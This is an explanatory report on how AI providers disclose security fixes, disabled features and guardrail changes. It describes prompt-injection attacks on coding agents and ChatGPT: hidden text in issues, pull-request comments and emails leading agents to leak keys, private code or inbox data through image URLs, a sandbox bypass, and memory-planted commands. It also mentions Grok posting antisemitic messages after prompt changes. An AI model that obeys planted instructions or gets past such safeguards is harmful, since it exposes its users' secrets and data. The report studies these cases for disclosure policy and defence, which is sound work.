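The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes Google's bounty as undisclosed, but Guan's own account and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* both give $1,337.

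A fix doesn't reach everyone at once here, because programmers often "pin" the tools in their automated jobs. A pinned job uses the version number written in its settings instead of fetching the newest version each time. Pinning is often sensible, since it stops an unexpected update from breaking the job, but a security fix doesn't arrive until somebody edits that number. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that he knew for certain some users had pinned a vulnerable version, and that without an advisory they might never find out. The Next Web adds that the scanning tools companies use to spot outdated software won't flag a flaw that has no CVE.

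It's unclear how many projects were in danger. By default, GitHub withholds secret keys from jobs that run on a change proposed from an outsider's copy of a project, so the attack on Anthropic's tool mainly threatened projects that had loosened this setting. Guan demonstrated the attacks himself and doesn't report that anyone else used them. But Lyons notes that an attacker could hide the evidence by restoring an innocent title and deleting the agent's message, so a project with nothing suspicious on its pages can't be sure it wasn't attacked.

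In November 2025, Anthropic added a warning to its documentation that the tool should review only contributions from trusted people. The documentation also recommends that a person approve each job an outsider triggers. This is good advice, and more candid than calling the problem fixed. But people read documentation mostly when they set a tool up, so a programmer who had installed the tool in September would have had no particular reason to read the page again after the warning was added.

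Anthropic's and GitHub's replies suggest a more principled reason for giving no notice. If a tool was never meant to resist prompt injection, a successful injection shows a known limit of the design, and there is arguably no vulnerability to announce. The CVE rules' advice on "inherently imperfect" defences partly supports this view. The view is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own rating of the flaw as critical, at 9.4 out of 10. Microsoft's 2024 policy would call for a CVE at that level even if customers had nothing to do. Customers would also presumably not have let the tool read strangers' text with secret keys at hand if they had understood its limits.

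Even users with the newest version had work to do, because the fixes were partial. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's extra instructions left its agent with the same tools as before. Anthropic had blocked the one command he used, and he thought an adapted attack would still work in principle, though he had not tried a full bypass. It was safer for each project to remove the tools and keys its agent didn't need. Only the projects could do that, and they would need to know why they should.

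A month later Anthropic defended another unannounced fix. Claude Code, its coding agent, has a sandbox that limits which outside addresses the agent can contact. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Guan had found a way around it. Anthropic had already released a fix on 31 March, three days before he filed his report, and closed the report as a duplicate. In The Register's *Even Claude agrees*, a spokesperson says the fix was in a public commit (a recorded change to the program's code) that "anyone can view".

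A public commit is a weak substitute for a notice. Users would have to read the code changes for each tool they use and recognise the one that closed a security hole. Attackers have more reason than most users to do this, so they may learn about the hole first.

Anthropic follows a stricter timetable when it finds flaws in other companies' software. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of sharing details with defenders after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. A separate policy generally covers outside researchers' reports about Anthropic's own products. Still, Anthropic issued no advisory in the about five months between the bounty for Guan's first report and his article. The company has since appointed a head of vulnerability disclosure, Lindsey Cerkovnik.

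### The advisories that followed

Nine days after Guan's article, Google published an advisory about different flaws in Gemini CLI, which other researchers had reported. The advisory is a much better example of how to notify users. GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) explains that the tool used to trust a project folder's settings automatically when it ran without a person present, which an attacker could abuse. It warns that after the update, some automated jobs will stop loading their settings and others may fail without an error message. It gives separate instructions for jobs that handle trusted material and jobs that handle text from strangers.

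According to Google's advisory, most users of the GitHub tool receive the latest Gemini CLI automatically, but anyone who has pinned a specific version should upgrade and then audit their settings. Users who got the update automatically still had to review their jobs. If Google had given them no notice because they already had the fix, they would have been left with broken jobs and no explanation.

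The CVE number came two months later. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the official record, is dated 24 June and gives the flaw the maximum score of 10. It links to the advisory but omits the warning that jobs may fail. The record is useful mainly because it helps word of the flaw reach firms that have never looked at Google's advisory page. For example, ADGM, the financial centre in Abu Dhabi, issued an alert that cited the CVE number, listed the affected and fixed versions and told organisations to treat the patch as an emergency.

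Anthropic published an advisory for a Claude Code flaw on 17 June, and MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) followed on 23 June. The flaw let the program's agent contact one outside website without asking permission. An attacker whose instructions reached the agent could use this access to send out files or passwords a little at a time. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), users with automatic updates had already received the fix and everyone else should update. The advisory doesn't suggest looking for signs of leaked data or replacing any keys, although the flaw affected every version from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163.

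The scores for this flaw also show how unreliable a severity threshold can be. The official record rates it 6.0 (medium), and GitLab lists it at 6.5. *CVE-2026-54316*, a page by the cloud-security company Wiz, rates it 9.1 (critical) under the same version of the scoring system that GitLab uses. If a provider announced only critical flaws, whether users heard about this one would depend on who scored it.

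In August, Elad Meged of Novee Security, one of the researchers credited in Google's advisory, presented the attacks in full at Black Hat. Meged had tested the agents on the companies' own projects with default settings, so the attacks did not depend on a customer's misconfiguration. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged found a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub tool, then two more, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that Anthropic released several patches before it assigned the single CVE.

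OpenAI's response shows another problem with not notifying users. Its coding agent, Codex, ran in two stages within one automated job, and an attacker could plant instructions in the first stage that the second, more powerful stage would follow. OpenAI separated the stages in its own project and documented that the file carrying the instructions was untrusted. Witts writes that the companies have patched all the flaws. That is true of OpenAI's own project, but Underhill reports the researchers' warning that similar two-stage jobs built by other organisations might still be vulnerable. OpenAI could not change those jobs with an update, so the organisations had to hear about the problem and make the change themselves.

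### Installing a fix and looking back

Installing a fix protects people from future attacks, but someone still has to find out whether anybody used the weakness before the fix, and deal with the consequences. The provider can install a server-side fix alone, which is why "no action needed" sounds natural, but it can seldom do the remaining work without customers' help, because they hold much of the evidence and have to repair much of the damage.

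Customers checking for past attacks usually start with their logs. They need to know roughly when the weakness existed, what traces an attack would have left, and whether they can trust the log, as Copilot's customers did. They need this information soon because many organisations delete logs after a few months. Guan first reported the flaw in Claude Code Security Review in October 2025. By the time he published in April, some projects may no longer have had records of their jobs from that autumn.

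A project can't wait until it's certain a key was stolen before replacing it. Even after the company has repaired the agent that leaked it, a stolen key keeps working until somebody cancels it or it expires. Anthropic could cancel keys it had issued, but the automated jobs in Guan's attacks could also hold keys to a project's databases or to other companies' services. Only the project's staff would know what those keys opened.

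Reviewing what an agent did is harder than checking for an intruder. An intruder with a stolen password may sign in from a strange place at three in the morning. An agent that follows a hidden instruction uses its normal permissions during its normal work, so an email it sends looks routine in the log. The office worker whose assistant read the doctored brochure would have to read the emails and work out whether anyone had wanted them sent. Guan similarly advises GitHub projects to go back through the issues they assigned to Copilot and check for hidden text.

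Some customers, such as the document assistant's maker and the office worker's employer, also have their own customers to inform. The legal duties to pass on news of a leak depend on somebody discovering it. If the developer repairs the model without telling anyone, everyone further down the chain may go on believing there is nothing to investigate.

Finding no evidence of an attack is a good reason for a provider to stay silent only if it checked its records, they were complete and would have shown an attack, and the flaw was not in the records themselves. If the provider can't rule out misuse before the fix, and customers have some way to check for it or limit the harm, it should tell them even though they all already have the fix.

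That test won't work for every improvement. Retraining a model to resist more hidden instructions is a security update, but the weakness it reduces has existed since the product's launch and could have been exploited through any document. Telling customers to re-examine everything their assistant has ever read would be useless. Asking them to look back makes most sense for a specific flaw with known dates and recognisable traces, such as the missing log entries or the website that Claude Code could contact without permission. For prompt injection in general, a standing warning and tighter permissions would probably help customers more.

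## Features switched off after prompt-injection attacks

When a researcher shows that hidden text can make an AI assistant leak private data, the operator often switches off the feature that let the data out. Users can see that the feature is gone, but they may assume the cause was a bug or cost-cutting and not suspect that their data was at risk while the feature was on.

### Why operators close the way out

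This kind of theft is possible only if the assistant reads text from a stranger, has access to private data, and can send data to the outside. The data often leaves through images. To show an image in a chat, the user's browser requests it from a web address. A hidden instruction can tell the assistant to write private information into that address, and the attacker's server then receives the information with the request. Simon Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, written when this weakness was found in GitHub's coding assistant in June 2024, lists five earlier cases, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

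Removing any one of the three would stop the theft, but a coding assistant that can't read other people's contributions or its user's private code isn't very useful. Training the model to ignore hidden instructions helps only some of the time. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* reports that, in security testing of the popular code editor, even leading models of the time could follow instructions planted in a bug report instead of answering the user's question about it.

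That leaves the ability to send data out, which is usually the easiest of the three to give up. Most people can work without images in a coding chat, and an assistant that can't display images can't leak data through them, even when the model follows a hidden instruction.

### Removed, restricted, optional or left on

An operator can remove a feature for everyone, as GitHub did with images in Copilot Chat. Users then need to know why it was removed and whether it will come back.

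A developer can also keep the feature but restrict it. After the tests described in GitHub's post, VS Code's agent began asking for confirmation before opening a web address it hadn't seen before. OpenAI has a similar safeguard, which is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. The request for approval is a good notice because it names the data and arrives when the user has to decide. If ChatGPT blocks the transmission, the user may get a poorer answer and no notice.

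Even a request for approval can mislead users if it doesn't explain why approval is needed. OpenAI says that some site owners ask it not to index their pages, and that ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to those sites. A user could easily conclude that the site is dangerous.

A third option is to let users decide whether to give up the feature. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode works this way, so users can benefit from it only if they know it exists.

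Finally, the operator can leave the feature on, with or without a warning. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a weakness, reported in 2025, that the vendor decided not to patch because it believed an existing VS Code setting, Workspace Trust, dealt with the problem. That setting lets people open unfamiliar code in a restricted mode that disables Copilot Chat, so they can switch the feature off one project at a time if they know they should. Willison quotes another researcher who said that Google had classed leaks through images in Antigravity, its coding program, as intended behaviour.

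### CamoLeak

In June 2025 Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found a way to steal private code through Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains that GitHub lets people add hidden comments to a proposed code change, and that Copilot could read them. When someone asked Copilot to explain the change, it worked with that person's permissions, so a hidden comment could direct it to search their private projects. In his tests, Mayraz extracted access keys for Amazon's cloud service and the description of an unfixed security flaw.

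GitHub had already responded to the 2024 discovery by stopping Copilot Chat in VS Code from displaying images from untrusted sites. Its website also blocked outside images unless they came through GitHub's own image server, Camo. Mayraz got around that block by sending data out through Camo.

According to Mayraz, GitHub then disabled images in Copilot Chat completely. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes the fix more narrowly. It reports that GitHub told Mayraz on 14 August that it no longer allowed people to use Camo to leak sensitive information. Both accounts may be accurate, but a user reading them couldn't tell whether GitHub had disabled all images or only some.

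GitHub doesn't seem to have announced the change to users at the time. Quintelier (2025), in *GitHub Weekly*, lists the company's public announcements for 11 to 17 August. These include the retirement, from 15 August, of a different Copilot feature, which completed text in descriptions of code changes, and a new field showing administrators when a Copilot user last signed in. None mentions images. GitHub could have announced the change later or written to some customers privately, but neither Legit Security nor SecurityWeek mentions such a notice. GitHub's post about VS Code, also from August, openly discusses other flaws but doesn't mention this change.

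GitHub already had a suitable format for announcing the change. Eight days before the fix, its *Deprecation of GPT-4o in Copilot Chat* (2025) told users that a model was no longer available, gave the date and recommended a replacement. A similar entry could have said that GitHub had removed images for security reasons, without explaining Mayraz's trick. Vulners' *GitHub*, which reproduces a summary of another Copilot leak, gives the cause and the fix in three sentences that would be of little use to an attacker.

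The details became public on 8 October, the date on the OECD AI incident monitor's entry *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). Users who noticed that images had disappeared therefore probably had no public explanation for nearly eight weeks.

People who hadn't noticed had more at stake, because removing images didn't cancel any project keys that had already been copied through a hidden comment. Project owners received the usual notification when someone posted a hidden comment, but GitHub didn't show them the hidden text. They could probably have searched old proposals for such comments if they had known to look. Mayraz doesn't report that anyone else used the attack or say whether GitHub checked.

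### The wrong CVE number

Legit Security rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 but gives no CVE number. MintMCP, a software company, and ThreatCluster's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Allows Data Exfiltration via CamoLeak* both call it CVE-2025-59145.

That number belongs to a small software package that an attacker altered in September 2025 to redirect cryptocurrency payments, according to MITRE's official record, *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025). GitHub itself assigned the number, which it reserved nearly four weeks after closing CamoLeak. ThreatCluster also dates CamoLeak's disclosure to April 2026, six months too late.

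The mistake could waste a security team's time, because the record's instructions to update the package, clear caches and rebuild affected web pages have nothing to do with Copilot. A team that didn't use the package might also conclude that CamoLeak couldn't have affected it. An advisory from GitHub, even one without a CVE number, would have given other sites a reliable source to copy.

### Lockdown Mode

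OpenAI closes some of the same routes, but only for people who opt in to Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the setting in February for organisations using the Enterprise, Edu, healthcare and teachers' versions of ChatGPT. On 4 June the company began extending it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions. OpenAI says most users don't need it, and recommends it for people such as executives and security staff at prominent organisations.

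OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page, explains what changes:

| Function | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only; results may be old or missing |
| Images from the web and in ordinary answers | ChatGPT may not show them |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for text and code | Users can't let the code it generates connect to the network |
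| Files | ChatGPT can't download them for analysis but can use those the user uploads |
| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Image generation, memory and shared conversations | No change |
| Codex | No change to its network access |

The page is unusually clear about the mode's limits. The mode aims to stop data from leaving, but hidden instructions in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still reach ChatGPT and make its answer wrong. Data theft also remains possible through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. An office worker who used the mode to summarise the supplier's brochure would have better protection for their letters, but could still get the planted recommendation.

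The Codex exception should be more prominent than a line on a help page. A programmer who turns on Lockdown Mode because they handle confidential code could reasonably assume that it covers OpenAI's coding agent. Any notice about a disabled feature needs to list the products the change covers, especially when people are likely to guess wrong.

People with personal accounts decide for themselves whether to use Lockdown Mode. On the web, they also see a "Lockdown Mode" label beside the message box, which they can use to turn the mode off for one chat. A user who needs current search results can then get them without giving up the protection in other chats. Because users can turn the mode off from the label, it has to make clear what doing so would expose.

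In a managed workspace, an administrator assigns employees to a role that has Lockdown Mode switched on, so an employee may find Deep Research missing without having chosen the mode. According to the help page, the Lockdown Mode role restricts a capability even if another role grants it, until a workspace owner removes the employee from the Lockdown Mode role. OpenAI can explain the setting in general, but only the employer can explain why it applies to this employee and whom to ask for an exception.

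### Elevated Risk labels

At the same time, OpenAI introduced a second kind of notice for features it leaves on. An "Elevated Risk" label marks a few functions in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex whose network-related risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. When a programmer gives Codex internet access, for example, the settings screen shows the label with an explanation of what will change, what the risks are and when such access makes sense.

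People see the warning while they are making the choice, but this works less well for those who chose earlier. Someone who allowed internet access in January 2026, before the labels existed, might have no reason to open that screen again.

OpenAI says it will remove a label once it decides that better security has reduced the risk enough for general use, and that the list of labelled features will change over time. It gives no test for "enough", such as a success rate for simulated attacks. A user who sees no label can't tell whether the feature was never especially risky or whether OpenAI recently decided the risk was acceptable. A dated entry explaining each removal would help people who had avoided a feature because of the warning, and would give outside researchers a claim to check.

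### ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and the word "fixed"

In 2025 the security company Radware found two attacks on ChatGPT that showed why blocking one method of attack isn't enough. The first, ShadowLeak, affected Deep Research, which can read a user's email and write a report on it. An attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for a summary of their inbox, the agent followed the instructions, put personal details into a web address and opened it.

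*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news article from January 2026, describes OpenAI's response to ShadowLeak, an attack that relied on the agent building a web address out of stolen details. OpenAI stopped it by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them. Radware then changed the attack slightly, and the new version, ZombieAgent, supplied complete addresses so that ChatGPT didn't have to build one.

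| | ShadowLeak | ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Radware reports it | 18 June 2025 | September 2025 |
| OpenAI fixes it | By early August; marked resolved on 3 September | 16 December 2025 |
| Details become public | 18 September 2025 | 8 January 2026 |

The ShadowLeak dates show that the word "fixed" can be imprecise. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that OpenAI called the flaw fixed by early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware (2025) gives only the September date, when OpenAI notified Radware of the fix. A customer deciding which reports to re-examine would need to know when the change took effect, and the two accounts leave that date uncertain by about a month.

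Radware reported a successor to ShadowLeak the same month that OpenAI marked ShadowLeak resolved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. "Resolved" may have been accurate for the attack in Radware's first report, but not for the danger customers would have had in mind, that an email from a stranger could make ChatGPT give away the contents of their inbox.

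OpenAI could honestly have told users that the reported method stopped working in Deep Research on a certain date, that it had tested the change against particular variations, and that other methods might still succeed. This would be less reassuring than "fixed", but it would give users a reason to disconnect a mailbox that Deep Research doesn't need.

OpenAI's statement to The Record was much more general. A spokesperson confirmed the report came through the company's bounty programme, said OpenAI continually improves its safeguards against prompt injection, and welcomed researchers' work. The statement did not say which connected services users should worry about or whether OpenAI had looked for earlier thefts.

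Only OpenAI could have answered that last question, because ShadowLeak ran entirely on its servers. Radware says the attack left no evidence on the customer's network and victims had no way to know about the theft. Radware also told The Record that it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw, but this is weak reassurance at best because Radware couldn't inspect OpenAI's records either.

TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* lists four forms of the attack, one of which planted a command in ChatGPT's memory, where the assistant keeps information for later conversations. Blocking the attacker's web addresses wouldn't necessarily delete that command, so a useful notice would have asked people who had connected an email account to review their saved memories. The article reports only that OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December, without explaining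 how.

Later that January, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explained to users how a web address can carry private data and how the company tries to prevent this. Explaining this class of attack is more useful to most people than announcing each repair, because the explanation remains true after a researcher finds a new way around the defence.

### What EU consumer law adds

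Some people who lose a feature have a legal right to be told about it. The European Union's *Digital Content Directive* (2019), which national laws put into effect, covers digital products and services that traders supply to consumers, including many supplied in exchange for personal data instead of money. It doesn't protect a company that buys ChatGPT for its staff, so the staff would have no rights under it at work, though they might when using the same product at home.

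Article 8 requires the trader to tell consumers about, and supply, the updates needed to keep the product "in conformity", including security updates. Roughly, a product is in conformity if its functions and security match the contract and what a consumer can reasonably expect. For a subscription, the duty lasts as long as the contract. Unlike the duty to inform users under the Cyber Resilience Act, it applies even if no attack has taken place. Its wording isn't limited to updates that consumers install themselves, although a later paragraph deals with people who fail to install one. A server-side change that closes a serious weakness therefore seems to require at least some notice.

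Article 19 covers changes beyond what conformity requires. For a product supplied over a period of time, the trader may make such a change only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader explains the change clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the product in more than a minor way, the trader must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The notice must describe the change, its timing and the right to cancel. The consumer can cancel free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later.

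A security reason may give a trader only limited protection when it removes a feature. Suppose OpenAI had responded to ShadowLeak by permanently removing Deep Research's access to email. It could argue that the removal was needed to keep the product secure, and so fell under Article 8 rather than Article 19, which provides for advance notice and a right to cancel. But under the directive, conformity also covers a product's functions. A consumer who had bought a year's subscription on the promise that Deep Research could read their inbox could argue that the product no longer matched the contract. If a court agreed, the consumer could ask for a repair and, if that failed, a lower price or an end to the contract.

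If Article 19 did apply, it would create the same difficulty in an emergency as ETSI's rule on announcing model updates. The article has no exception for a feature that attackers are already using. A trader would probably switch the feature off at once and argue later about whether its notice was "reasonably in advance". A trader that told consumers the same day, and explained the reason and their right to cancel, would be in a much better position than one that said nothing for eight weeks. The loss of images in a coding chat might count as minor, in which case a clear explanation would be enough.

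Under the directive, consumers also can't cancel if the trader lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version remains in conformity. This exception suits a redesigned menu better than an insecure feature, because the old version of the feature may fail the security requirement. An optional setting such as Lockdown Mode mostly avoids the problem, since people who leave it off lose nothing.

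A warning label probably doesn't excuse a product that falls below the security a consumer can reasonably expect. The directive allows such a shortfall if the trader specifically points it out when the contract is made and the consumer accepts it expressly and separately. A label on a settings screen that the consumer first opens months later would be unlikely to meet those conditions.

### What a notice about a disabled feature should contain

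Users need seven facts when a feature is switched off. The right-hand column shows how many of those facts people could learn about the removal of images from Copilot Chat, even after the details came out in October 2025.

| Fact | Images in Copilot Chat |
|---|---|
| What stopped working | Images in answers, though accounts differ on how many |
| Since when | 14 August 2025 at the latest |
| For whom | Users of Copilot Chat on GitHub's website; other versions unclear |
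| Why | A hidden comment could leak private code through images |
| For how long | Not stated |
| What to use instead | Not stated |
| Whether past use was exposed | Researcher showed it was possible; no public finding on actual theft |

Operators can easily supply most of these. GitHub's *Updates to available models in Copilot on web* (2026), an ordinary product notice, told users that GitHub had removed all Gemini models and several others from the web chat to make answers more consistent. It also named the companies whose models remained and pointed to a current list. Adding a security reason to this format would take one more sentence.

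The operator may not know how long a feature will stay off, because that depends on whether engineers can find a safer design. It can tell users this and give a date for the next update, which helps them decide whether to wait or rebuild their work around another tool. When the feature returns, the operator should send a second notice explaining what has changed. Otherwise, people who stopped using it for good reason won't know whether that reason still applies.

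Advice on alternatives also needs care. If an assistant can no longer fetch files from a shared folder, its users will probably download the files and upload them by hand. That may be the right workaround, but a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still distort the assistant's summary of it. Users who switch to a different assistant may face the same weakness, since many products have had it.

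Operators will find it hardest to write about whether data was exposed before the shutdown, and will be most tempted to leave this out. "We have no evidence of misuse" can mean that good records showed no theft, or that the records aren't good enough to tell. Operators have to say which, because if they can't tell, a user whose private code contained a password should replace that password.

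## Changes to safety guardrails

A stricter guardrail leaves the interface and model name unchanged, so users discover it only when the system refuses a request it used to accept. By contrast, when GitHub removed images from Copilot Chat, users could see that the images were gone.

### What a user notices

The most obvious sign of a changed guardrail is that the system refuses a request it used to accept. When an office worker's AI assistant refuses to process a tenancy agreement, the worker can't tell whether the cause is the document, the wording of the request or a change made by the software company.

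A routing change is harder to spot because the user still gets an answer. If the operator starts sending suspicious documents to a weaker model, the summary of a contract may miss a clause that the stronger model would have caught, and the user would have to read the whole contract to find out. Answers may also take longer, since some operators now pause a request while they run an extra check. But a model's answers vary anyway, and any online service is sometimes slow, so users who suspect a change have little evidence of one.

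Programs that use a model through an API can fail without anybody noticing. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when the classifiers block a program's request, the program receives the standard HTTP success code, along with the reason the model stopped. A program that checks only for error codes will treat the job as finished and may file an empty summary. Programmers who know about this can prevent it by checking the reason or by naming a second model to take over.

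Users can't assume that their own words caused a refusal. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories. If an attached document triggered the refusal, rewording the question won't help.

### Why the model's name stays the same

A model's name usually identifies only its weights, so a company can change the classifiers, system prompt or routing around them and keep the name. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, added a stricter security classifier in July and loosened the biology classifier in August, all without changing the model's name. The August change appears on the help page as a note in brackets, "Classifier updated: August 6, 2026".

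A model can also change while its name stays the same. Programmers often request a model by an alias, a name that the provider can reassign to a newer version. Abraham and Bucknall traced one alias, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A programmer who needs stability can instead request a snapshot, a fixed version of a model. But outsiders have no public way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind a snapshot's name are the ones the provider tested.

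The same model can also have different guardrails depending on who runs it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's API does not apply that filter. Two companies could therefore build the same assistant on the same snapshot, one on Azure and one on OpenAI's API, and have different requests refused.

### Silent updates

Abraham and Bucknall call a change to a deployed AI system a silent update if it makes a real difference to what users experience and the provider doesn't disclose it publicly. For scoring, they use a more exact test and count a change as silent unless the provider links it to a named version and an effective date. A post that only announced "improved safeguards" would fail that test. An undisclosed classifier change would count as silent even if the model's weights stayed the same.

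The test is awkward to apply to guardrails because they rarely have their own version names. Anthropic's notice about the July classifier named Fable 5 and gave a date, which probably passes the test. But the model was also called Fable 5 in June, under the old classifier, so a customer reporting a problem still has to say when it happened. Companies could solve this by numbering each set of guardrails separately from the model.

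Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell API access to their own models on how much they disclose. The 29 questions covered topics such as version names, changelogs and safety tests, and the maximum score was 37 points. The average was 16.4 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each scored 15, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8. Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because the two questions about chatbots didn't apply to Cohere.

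| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Version or date in the API's model names | 9 of 9 |
| Changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documented way to request one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on behaviour changes in particular versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes flagged in those notes | 2 of 9 |
| List of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
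| Chatbot updates in the developers' changelog | 1 of 7 |
| Exact snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |

The paper gives the figure for behaviour changes as four of nine in words but three of nine in the score beside them. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, though both are a minority.

Of the eight providers that keep a changelog, only two flag safety-relevant changes in it, and this is the most important difference for users. Companies reliably announce new models and prices, but a customer could read every entry and still not learn that a filter had become stricter. Chatbot users learn even less, because none of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot discloses which model snapshot is answering.

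The paper also covers seven hosts, companies such as Together AI and Groq that run other developers' models for customers. Six hosts scored three out of four on the questions written for hosts, and Fireworks AI scored two. Most lost their point for not disclosing technical changes they make when running a model, such as storing its weights less precisely.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so another rater might have judged some borderline cases differently. The zeros are probably more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each one. The scores cover only what outsiders can see, so a provider that warns its business customers privately gets no credit for it. A high score also doesn't guarantee good notice. OpenAI had the highest total, yet in February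 2026 it was moving some users of its coding agent to an older model without an on-screen message.

Customers could look for silent updates by sending the same questions every week and counting the refusals, or by tracking the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. However, six of the nine providers' terms restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage such tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

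### Three triggers for disclosure

Laws and codes often require disclosure of a "material" or "substantial" change without defining how large a change must be to qualify. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing those words with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark results, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Re-evaluate the system fully |
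| Drift | A large enough change in behaviour across many test prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to parts such as the system prompt, classifiers, routing or tools | Log and disclose the change within a set time |

In a hypothetical case, a company learns of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and adds a filter to block it. On a fixed set of 1,000 test requests, the system then refuses 90, up from 40 before the change.

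The component trigger clearly applies because the company has changed a filter. It would apply even if the number of refusals had stayed at 40.

Whether the drift trigger applies depends on what the company measures. The filter turned 50 answers into refusals and did not affect the other 950 requests, so an average over all the responses might barely change. If the company measures how often the system returns a correctly completed form, the result could fall by as much as five percentage points, because each refusal would count as a failure.

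The capability trigger depends on what counts as a "significant" change in refusals, but Abraham and Bucknall give no figure. The new filter would meet a threshold of three percentage points but not one of ten, even though refusals more than doubled. The number of test requests also matters, because with only 100, the same percentages would mean a rise from four refusals to nine, which could easily be chance.

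If the capability trigger applied, the company would face the heaviest of the three duties for a change meant to make its system safer. It might then weaken or delay the filter to stay below the threshold. A sensible version of the rule would let the company switch on an emergency filter before re-evaluating the system.

The meaning of the percentages also depends on which requests were tested. If all 1,000 were attempted jailbreaks, the rise to 9% would be a small improvement. If they were ordinary, harmless requests, the filter would now be blocking one more in every twenty. Users need the figure for harmless requests, because that is the part of the change they will encounter.

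Providers could tune their systems to the test. A company that knew the 1,000 requests could adjust its filter to treat them as before while refusing more of everything else. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest changing the test regularly or letting qualified outsiders use questions that the provider hasn't seen. They say these measures would reduce the problem but not remove it.

The component trigger is the least exposed to this kind of gaming because it doesn't depend on a test result. But outsiders can't inspect a company's classifiers, so they have to trust the company to log every change. If a provider makes many changes, its log would also be too long for most customers to read. It would make sense to log everything but send notices only about changes likely to affect people's work. The three triggers don't require such notices. They produce evaluations, documents and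 log entries, which an operator would still have to turn into something the office worker could use.

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the proposal because it would raise their costs and expose them to more audits. They point out that aviation and medicine already have formal rules for disclosing changes, but they don't claim that AI carries the same risks.

### Grok's system prompt

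Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had its system prompt changed twice without authorisation in early 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, records that the first change caused political censorship and the second, in May, led Grok to make racially charged statements. The institute dates the first change to February 2024, apparently a mistake for February 2025. Neither incident required a change to the model's weights.

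xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promising to keep them up to date. This was unusually open. In November 2025 the institute found that only xAI and Anthropic, of the eight companies it examined, published the prompts of their main systems.

In July 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok 4's prompt not to trust outside sources about its own identity, to stop it from giving its surname as Hitler. Because the prompts were published, Willison could quote both the new wording and a later addition, and anyone who noticed that Grok answered such questions differently could find out why.

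But the record was incomplete. That same month, Grok posted antisemitic messages, which xAI blamed partly on an instruction telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this instruction had never appeared in the published history. He called xAI's manual process for updating the prompts inadequate and suggested that new prompts be added to the history automatically when the company starts using them.

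xAI doesn't seem to have kept its promise. In late August 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that it had last updated the Grok prompts on 18 November 2025, although it had updated other projects that same August. It is possible that Grok's prompts didn't change for nine months, but this is hard to believe of a company that rewrote them several times in one month of 2025. An outdated copy can be worse than none, because a reader might use it to explain behaviour that comes from a newer prompt.

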